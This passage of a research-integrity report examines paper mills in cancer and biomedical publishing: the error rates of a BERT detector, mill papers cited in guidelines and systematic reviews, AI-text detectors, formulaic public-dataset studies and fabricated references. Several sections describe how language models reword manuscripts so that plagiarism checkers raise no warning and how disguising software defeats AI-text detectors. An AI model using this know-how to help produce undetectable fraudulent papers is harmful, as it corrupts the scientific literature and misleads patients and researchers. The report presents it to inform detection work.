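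Whether these errors matter depends on which papers the model wrongly flags. If 29% of the flagged papers are genuine, as the internal test implies, and are cited as often as unflagged papers, they would lower the flagged group's average. For that group to have 50% to 100% more citations than unflagged papers, the actual mill papers would need about 70% to 140% more. In that case Barnett is right, and the published gap is too small.

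But the wrongly flagged papers may be mostly genuine work on fashionable topics. If they received twice as many citations as unflagged papers, and the mill papers only 30% more, the flagged group would still have about 50% more citations overall. Genuine papers would account for more than half of that excess. Day's objection is therefore serious. Checking a sample of the highly cited flagged papers by hand would do more to answer it than screening more journals.

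BMC publishes both *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*. Its publishing director, Selene Carey, said that BMC was organising a review of the findings and would act where appropriate, 许 reported in July. Carey declined to comment during the review on whether suspect papers had inflated the journals' impact factors. It is unclear what the review concluded. BMC is well placed to investigate because it should have records of how each reference list changed during peer review and how often people opened each article.

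### Suspect papers in guidelines, patents and reviews

Citations from other mill papers mainly distort careers and journal rankings, but those in medical guidelines could affect patients. The best recent evidence on guideline citations comes from neuroscience. An analysis posted on 31 August 2026 traced nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author who claimed to belong to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited these papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026).

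Retraction Watch reported in 2022 that the network was a scheme for selling authorship. The network's name began to appear on papers in 2019, often alongside authors from several countries. A separate case study, *Beyond Retractions* (2026), describes its members as citing one another and acknowledging a fake funder. Barnett's team suspects similar mutual citation in cancer research.

The Pharmakon papers were identified by a stated affiliation, so the doubts about the language model do not apply to them. However, a paper with a bought name on it may still contain real data, and a guideline may cite a paper only as background, so the number of guideline citations does not show how many recommendations rest on false results.

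Some evidence for cancer comes from systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question and often form the basis of guidelines. *Citation Contamination of Systematic Review Literature in the Life Sciences*, a preprint, matched the reference lists of reviews against papers that journals had retracted as mill products. It found such papers in 179 reviews, or 0.179%, which implies that about 100,000 were checked. Cancer research was the most affected field. The later journal version, *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (2025), counted 124 citations made after the cited paper was retracted, 13 of them more than 500 days later.

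The true share of affected reviews must be higher, because the count covers only retracted mill papers. It may still be far below the share of cancer papers that the model flagged. Reviews of treatments rely mainly on clinical trials, which the first screen excluded, whereas many of the flagged papers are laboratory studies.

Laboratory studies can affect patients less directly, by influencing which genes and drugs researchers test. In 2022, Byrne and colleagues found that suspect genetics research informs other scientists' work, including clinical trials, according to Live Science's *Fake studies are slowing lifesaving medical research*. A trial based on a fabricated result would waste money and expose volunteers to a drug with little chance of helping them, even if no guideline cited the original paper.

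## Generative AI and the future of text-based detection

Most of the retracted papers used to train the cancer detector appeared between 2013 and 2023, so mills probably wrote nearly all of them without generative AI (models that write text or make images on request). The detector relies on mills reusing templates, but a mill no longer needs to do that if a language model writes each manuscript from scratch.

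### Templates without repeated wording

In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (2025), Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, including Barnett, tested how well publishers' existing checks detect rewritten text. They used language models from OpenAI and Google to produce new versions of three published health studies, spending about two hours on each, and ran them through iThenticate, a leading plagiarism checker. The overall similarity scores were 14%, 19% and 26%, and none would have triggered an automatic warning.

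The cancer detector might handle reworded text better than a plagiarism checker, because BERT responds to broader patterns than matching passages. A reworded abstract about silencing a gene in gastric cancer still has the same subject. Scancar and colleagues could test this by having a language model rewrite the abstracts of their test cases and counting how many the detector still flags. If it still flagged most of them, it would be robust to rewording, but that would also suggest that it relies heavily on topic and could wrongly flag honest researchers' papers on the same genes.

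Text from language models also has its own patterns. *Detecting Fraud-Associated Characteristics in the Medical AI Literature* reports that papers retracted for AI-generated content contained twice as much boilerplate as other kinds of retracted paper. A detector retrained on such papers could learn to recognise this boilerplate, but many honest authors now use the same models, so it could flag their papers too.

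### How many honest authors use AI

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing or editing by December 2025. For abstracts alone, the figure was 68%. The team analysed 1.19 million papers from 2017 to 2025, using as markers 379 words that became much more common after ChatGPT's release.

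The method compares how often a word occurs with how often it would have occurred without AI, which the team projected from the trend of 2018 to 2022. In December 2025, for instance, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with a projected 33%. If *q* is the observed share and *p* the projected one, the share of AI-assisted texts β must satisfy:

β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

For "these", this gives 0.17 / 0.67, or at least 25%. A single word gives a low minimum because not all AI-assisted abstracts contain it. The team therefore counted abstracts with at least one word from a larger set, and chose the set that gave the highest reliable minimum. In simulations, this minimum came within two percentage points of the true share. The projection is the main weakness, since people may have picked up these words from reading AI text.

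AI use varies greatly between countries. In 2025, 82% of papers from China and 80% from Taiwan showed signs of AI assistance, but only 28% of those from the UK. The vocabulary of papers from non-English-speaking countries also moved much closer to that of papers from English-speaking ones. This could help honest Chinese authors if the cancer detector penalises unpolished English. But a version retrained on AI-written mill papers could become biased against these authors in a new way, because they use the same AI models as the mills more than most authors do. To avoid this, the genuine papers used for retraining would have to include plenty of AI-edited ones from China.

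With the internal test's error rates and a prevalence of 10%, about 71% of flags are right. If fresh wording cut the detector's sensitivity from 87% to 40%, and honest authors' use of AI doubled the false-positive rate from 4% to 8%, only 36% of flags would be right. Both changes are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the detector's accuracy on papers from 2025 or 2026.

The best figures for cancer research come from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI-text detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to the association's ten journals from 2021 to 2024. It flagged only 0.22% of those submitted before ChatGPT's release, which must be false positives. In 2024 it found AI-generated text in 23% of abstracts (2,749 of 11,959) and 10% of methods sections. Holzwarth and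 colleagues' estimate for published biomedical abstracts that year was higher, at 31%, perhaps because their method also detects light editing.

*AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI, although the publisher required it. Journals were considerably more likely to reject a manuscript before peer review if it contained AI-generated text, wherever its authors worked. The tool could not distinguish abstracts written entirely by AI from those AI had only translated or edited, so the share it flagged, 23%, is not a measure of fraud.

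### Detecting AI-written text

Detectors have become very good at recognising text that a model wrote from scratch. *SnapJudge* (October 2026) describes detectors for scientific writing that caught more than 88% of prose passages under 100 words that leading models wrote, and wrongly flagged one human passage in 1,000. Most abstracts are longer, which makes detection easier.

Edited text is much harder to detect. With a stricter limit of one wrong flag in 10,000, SnapJudge caught 39% of model-polished passages in one set of tests. In another set, where a model had polished only a tenth of the sentences, SnapJudge caught 2%.

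Missing lightly edited text is arguably the right result, since many journals allow such editing. Other detectors often flag it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial products, Pangram and GPTZero, on published abstracts. Neither flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015. After a language model had refined human-written abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. Fewer than 4% of fully AI-rewritten abstracts remained detectable after being run through software designed to disguise AI writing. A journal that treated these flags as evidence of misconduct would therefore wrongly accuse many honest authors, while missing paper mills that use such software.

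Human readers are not a reliable substitute. *Confidence without consensus?*, a study of urology abstracts, cites earlier experiments in which reviewers' accuracy ranged from roughly chance to moderate. In one otolaryngology study, their accuracy was 44.7%.

### The language of fraudulent papers

Fraud may leave traces in language whether or not AI wrote the text. *Retractions Revisited* (Markowitz, October 2026) compared the full texts of 800 papers retracted for fraud with those of 800 unretracted papers, all from 2013 to 2025. The papers were paired by journal and year, and 98% of pairs also matched on topic.

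| Method | Papers classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Five measures of obscure writing, such as jargon and abstraction | 60.7% |
| A language model's numerical summary of each paper | 73.9% |
| Individual words and word pairs | 75.6% |

A model based on more than 100 categories of words had an accuracy of 71.6%, with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 68%. If 10% of papers were fraudulent, only about a fifth of the papers it flagged would be fraudulent. Markowitz concludes that language can support an investigation but is probably not accurate enough to detect new cases of fraud.

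The cancer detector classified 91% to 93% of its test papers correctly. Markowitz's scores must be lower partly because the test included fraud by individual researchers, who have no common template. But Markowitz also removed most differences in journal and topic, which Scancar and colleagues did not, so the lower scores strengthen the suspicion that topic and house style account for some of the cancer detector's accuracy.

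Fraudulent papers contained fewer adjectives, which Markowitz attributes to a lack of detail about work that never took place. They were also easier to read than the controls, the reverse of what an earlier study had found. Markowitz suggests the mills' formulaic writing could be the reason. If so, the linguistic signs of fraud can change within a decade, even before most mills switch to AI.

### Papers from public datasets

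The clearest growth since 2022 is in papers that analyse public datasets such as NHANES, a US government survey of health and nutrition, and so need neither a laboratory nor invented data. A typical paper tests whether one measurement is associated with one disease, and the same analysis can be repeated with thousands of other pairs. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found an average of four such NHANES papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 between 1 January and 9 October 2024.

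Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, extended the search to 36 datasets. They used the publication counts for 2014 to 2022 to forecast later years, and found nine datasets whose 2025 count exceeded the forecast's 95% confidence interval. These nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than forecast. The number of genomics papers, used as a comparison, grew by a factor of only 1.4.

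Titles became more uniform too. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US public health database, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. The number of papers from China grew 4.2-fold across the nine datasets, compared with 1.9-fold for the rest of the world, but American authors drove the growth in papers using TriNetX, a network of medical records.

Maupin and colleagues found 411 NHANES papers that tested the same association in the same population as another paper, with at most minor changes such as a different age range. The number of these papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers published within one year tested the association between the same dietary and lifestyle score and chronic kidney disease.

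None of this proves that mills wrote the papers, and Spick and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish mill papers from those that individuals write quickly with AI. The data are also real, so journals have little basis for retraction. "It's useless papers, but they are not fake," the pharmacologist Charles Khouri said of studies based on FAERS, a US database of reported drug side effects, adding "Probably". Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) counted only two retractions among these studies. A detector trained on retracted papers will therefore have almost no examples of such papers to learn from.

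Some journals have responded by restricting this type of study, whatever its wording. *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* published 174 FAERS papers in 2024, nearly 60% of its output, and stopped considering unsolicited ones in July 2025. Frontiers now requires authors to confirm results from health datasets with independent data. Its pharmacology journal had rejected 739 FAERS papers since July 2024. PLOS has introduced common standards for the research question and the age of the dataset. Two large publishers now automatically reject most papers that use public health data, according to NYU Tandon's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*.

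These rules are hard to evade by rewriting, but they also exclude useful work. Khouri estimates that perhaps 60% to 70% of the changes to drug labels after a drug reaches the market come from databases like FAERS. An analysis of such data linked the diabetes drug pioglitazone to bladder cancer, and later studies supported the link. Requiring independent confirmation seems better than a ban because it excludes fewer sound studies.

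### Why flags fell after 2022

The yearly number of flagged cancer papers peaked in 2022 and then declined slightly. Scancar and colleagues suggest three explanations, which predict different things.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Publishers and researchers blocked more mill papers | Flags fell mainly at publishers that tightened their checks, while mills kept submitting as many manuscripts |
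| Mills changed their templates, perhaps using AI | Flags fell at most publishers, and recent unflagged papers contain more wrong sequences and reused images than older unflagged ones |
| PubMed had not yet listed all recent papers | The number of flags for 2023 and 2024 rises in a new download |

Late listing is the easiest explanation to check and probably the least important. The team downloaded PubMed in March 2025, more than a year after the last papers of 2023 appeared. Missing papers would lower the total number of cancer papers as well as the number flagged. QUT reported that the flagged share also peaked in 2022, and late listing would lower that share only if journals with many flagged papers were slower to appear in PubMed.

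The timing fits countermeasures fairly well, since Wiley was closing Hindawi journals in this period, but it also fits a change of templates. The retracted papers used for training also peak in 2022, so the model should be best at recognising wording from that period and may miss more papers from each later year. Scancar and colleagues could check this by measuring sensitivity on mill papers from 2023 and 2024. Many of those papers will have been retracted only recently, since journals are slow to retract.

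Mills may also have moved to other subjects. Spick and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2025, papers using The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large collection of tumour data, fell by about 20% and those using the Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia fell by about 40%, while papers using the nine suspect health datasets tripled. These figures don't prove that mills switched, because many papers using the two cancer resources are genuine. But if a mill did switch, the cancer screen would miss most of its new papers, because it excludes papers without a cancer keyword and flags under 2% of epidemiology papers.

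Published figures don't yet distinguish the effects of countermeasures from those of changes by the mills. Breaking down the flags for 2021 to 2024 by publisher would be a good start and would need no new data.

### Fabricated references

Language models sometimes invent references to papers that don't exist. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched for these in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results as a letter in *The Lancet*. Their AI-assisted audit verified 97.1 million references and identified 4,406 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the rates:

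| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz thinks many were honest mistakes by authors who didn't check an AI tool's output. In one extreme case, 18 of 30 references appeared to be invented. Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers by February. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, noted that the team had validated its method on 500 records but published few details of how it worked.

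A fabricated reference is firm evidence of carelessness, and an editor can confirm it in minutes, but it doesn't reliably show that a paper came from a mill. Fabricated references are also too rare to help find many mills. Even in 2026, only 0.36% of papers had one.

*Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a free tool that automatically compares each reference with a database of real papers. It caught the great majority of known fabricated references from a 2025 AI conference, but missed a few that closely resembled a real paper. Authors can run a similar check before submitting, and the leading models of late 2026 can look up references themselves. Fabricated references may therefore become rarer even if the number of AI-written papers doesn't fall. A real reference that doesn't support the claim it is cited for is harder to detect, and the AI ethics researcher Mohammad Hosseini considers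 inaccurate and biased citations the bigger problem.

### Signals that new wording does not remove

| Signal | Why rewording does not help a mill | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The published results must follow from the files | Models can simulate plausible data |
| Reagent identities | A wrong gene sequence is wrong in any text | A careful mill can use correct sequences |
| Images | A reused picture stays the same | Models can make new pictures |
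| Author identity | A real person must take responsibility for the work | Many buyers are real researchers |
| Submission records | Publishers can see duplicate submissions and late changes of authors | No publisher sees every submission |
| Citation networks | Sold citations must appear in published papers | Honest specialists also cite each other |

Generative AI most weakens the checks on a paper's contents. Older checks on numbers, for example, look for impossible values. If 20 people each give a whole-number score, the average can be 3.45 or 3.50 but not 3.47. Someone who invents averages can easily make this mistake, but a program that generates all 20 scores and then calculates the average will not. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) similarly argues that such tools were not designed for papers written entirely by a model, including the tables, and proposes a detector for AI-fabricated tables instead.

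Raw data are still worth requesting. Markowitz found that papers retracted for fraud were less likely than their controls to share data openly. A spreadsheet is easy to fabricate, but original instrument files, dated laboratory records and stored samples are much harder to fake consistently, and an institution can inspect them.

Signs of the trade in papers should remain useful for longer than signs in the text, because a mill still has to find buyers and place many papers. *Detecting Fraud-Associated Characteristics in the Medical AI Literature* identified a group of 133 papers whose co-authors recurred far more often than usual, and journals had retracted 47% of them. Better text generation does not hide this pattern, but the pattern can also have an innocent cause, such as members of a large laboratory publishing together.

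### Language models as integrity checkers

A language model could in principle read a whole paper and look for contradictions, impossible methods and missing controls. The published evidence is discouraging, but it comes from weak models. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers, and the models classed 82% to 88% of them as not retracted.

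Thelwall also asked the models whether papers in eight journals contained "clear errors" in their methods. One model reported errors in at least 97% of the papers in every journal, too many for an editor to use the results. Thelwall checked the reported errors in 30 papers, and only two papers had plausible ones that might be serious.

All three models Thelwall tested were open-weight models from 2025 that ran without internet access, so they could not look up whether a paper had been retracted. Current models can search the web. The leading models of late 2026 are also far better at technical reasoning and can run code to recalculate a paper's results. Thelwall's findings are therefore little evidence of what these newer models could do. A useful test would give them full paper-mill papers and genuine papers on the same topics, then have experts check how many of the reported faults are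 real. No such test of the newest models seems to have appeared.

### Better detectors or different incentives

Scancar and colleagues expect an arms race, but think their detector could keep improving if they retrained it with newly confirmed mill papers and used the full text. Combining it with other signals should help more than retraining alone. Retraining depends on retractions, which often come years after publication, so the detector would always be learning from old papers. Other signals, such as a wrong sequence or a suspicious change of authors, provide evidence immediately. *Detecting Fraud-Associated Characteristics in the Medical AI Literature* found different signs in different kinds of fraud, which supports using several specialised detectors.

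Other researchers want to make mass production harder. Spick and colleagues recommend controlled access to health data and mandatory preregistration, in which researchers record their planned analysis before they begin it. Preregistration would stop an author from testing thousands of associations and reporting only the striking ones. They also raise a more radical option, in which journals would treat simple associations in open datasets as already available and not publish them.

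Controlled access alone has a mixed record. Two of the nine suspect datasets, a Chinese survey of ageing and a collection of intensive-care records, already require an application or credentials, and TriNetX requires an institutional licence. The number of papers using them still grew 2.9-fold, 2.3-fold and 8-fold, respectively, between 2022 and 2025. Data providers would have to tie approval to a specific, registered question to make much difference. Restricting access also hinders honest research, and *Safeguarding open science from exploitative practices* (2025) weighs this against how easily people can exploit fully open data.

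The equivalent for laboratory cancer research would be a requirement to deposit original data with every paper. This would raise a mill's costs considerably, but only if somebody examined the files. Journals could use detectors to decide which files to examine first, so the two approaches work better together. Neither removes the demand for papers. Spick and colleagues note that China's supreme court has called on lower courts to crack down on the paper-mill industry, but a doctor who needs three papers for promotion can now produce them with a language model and a public dataset, without paying a mill.
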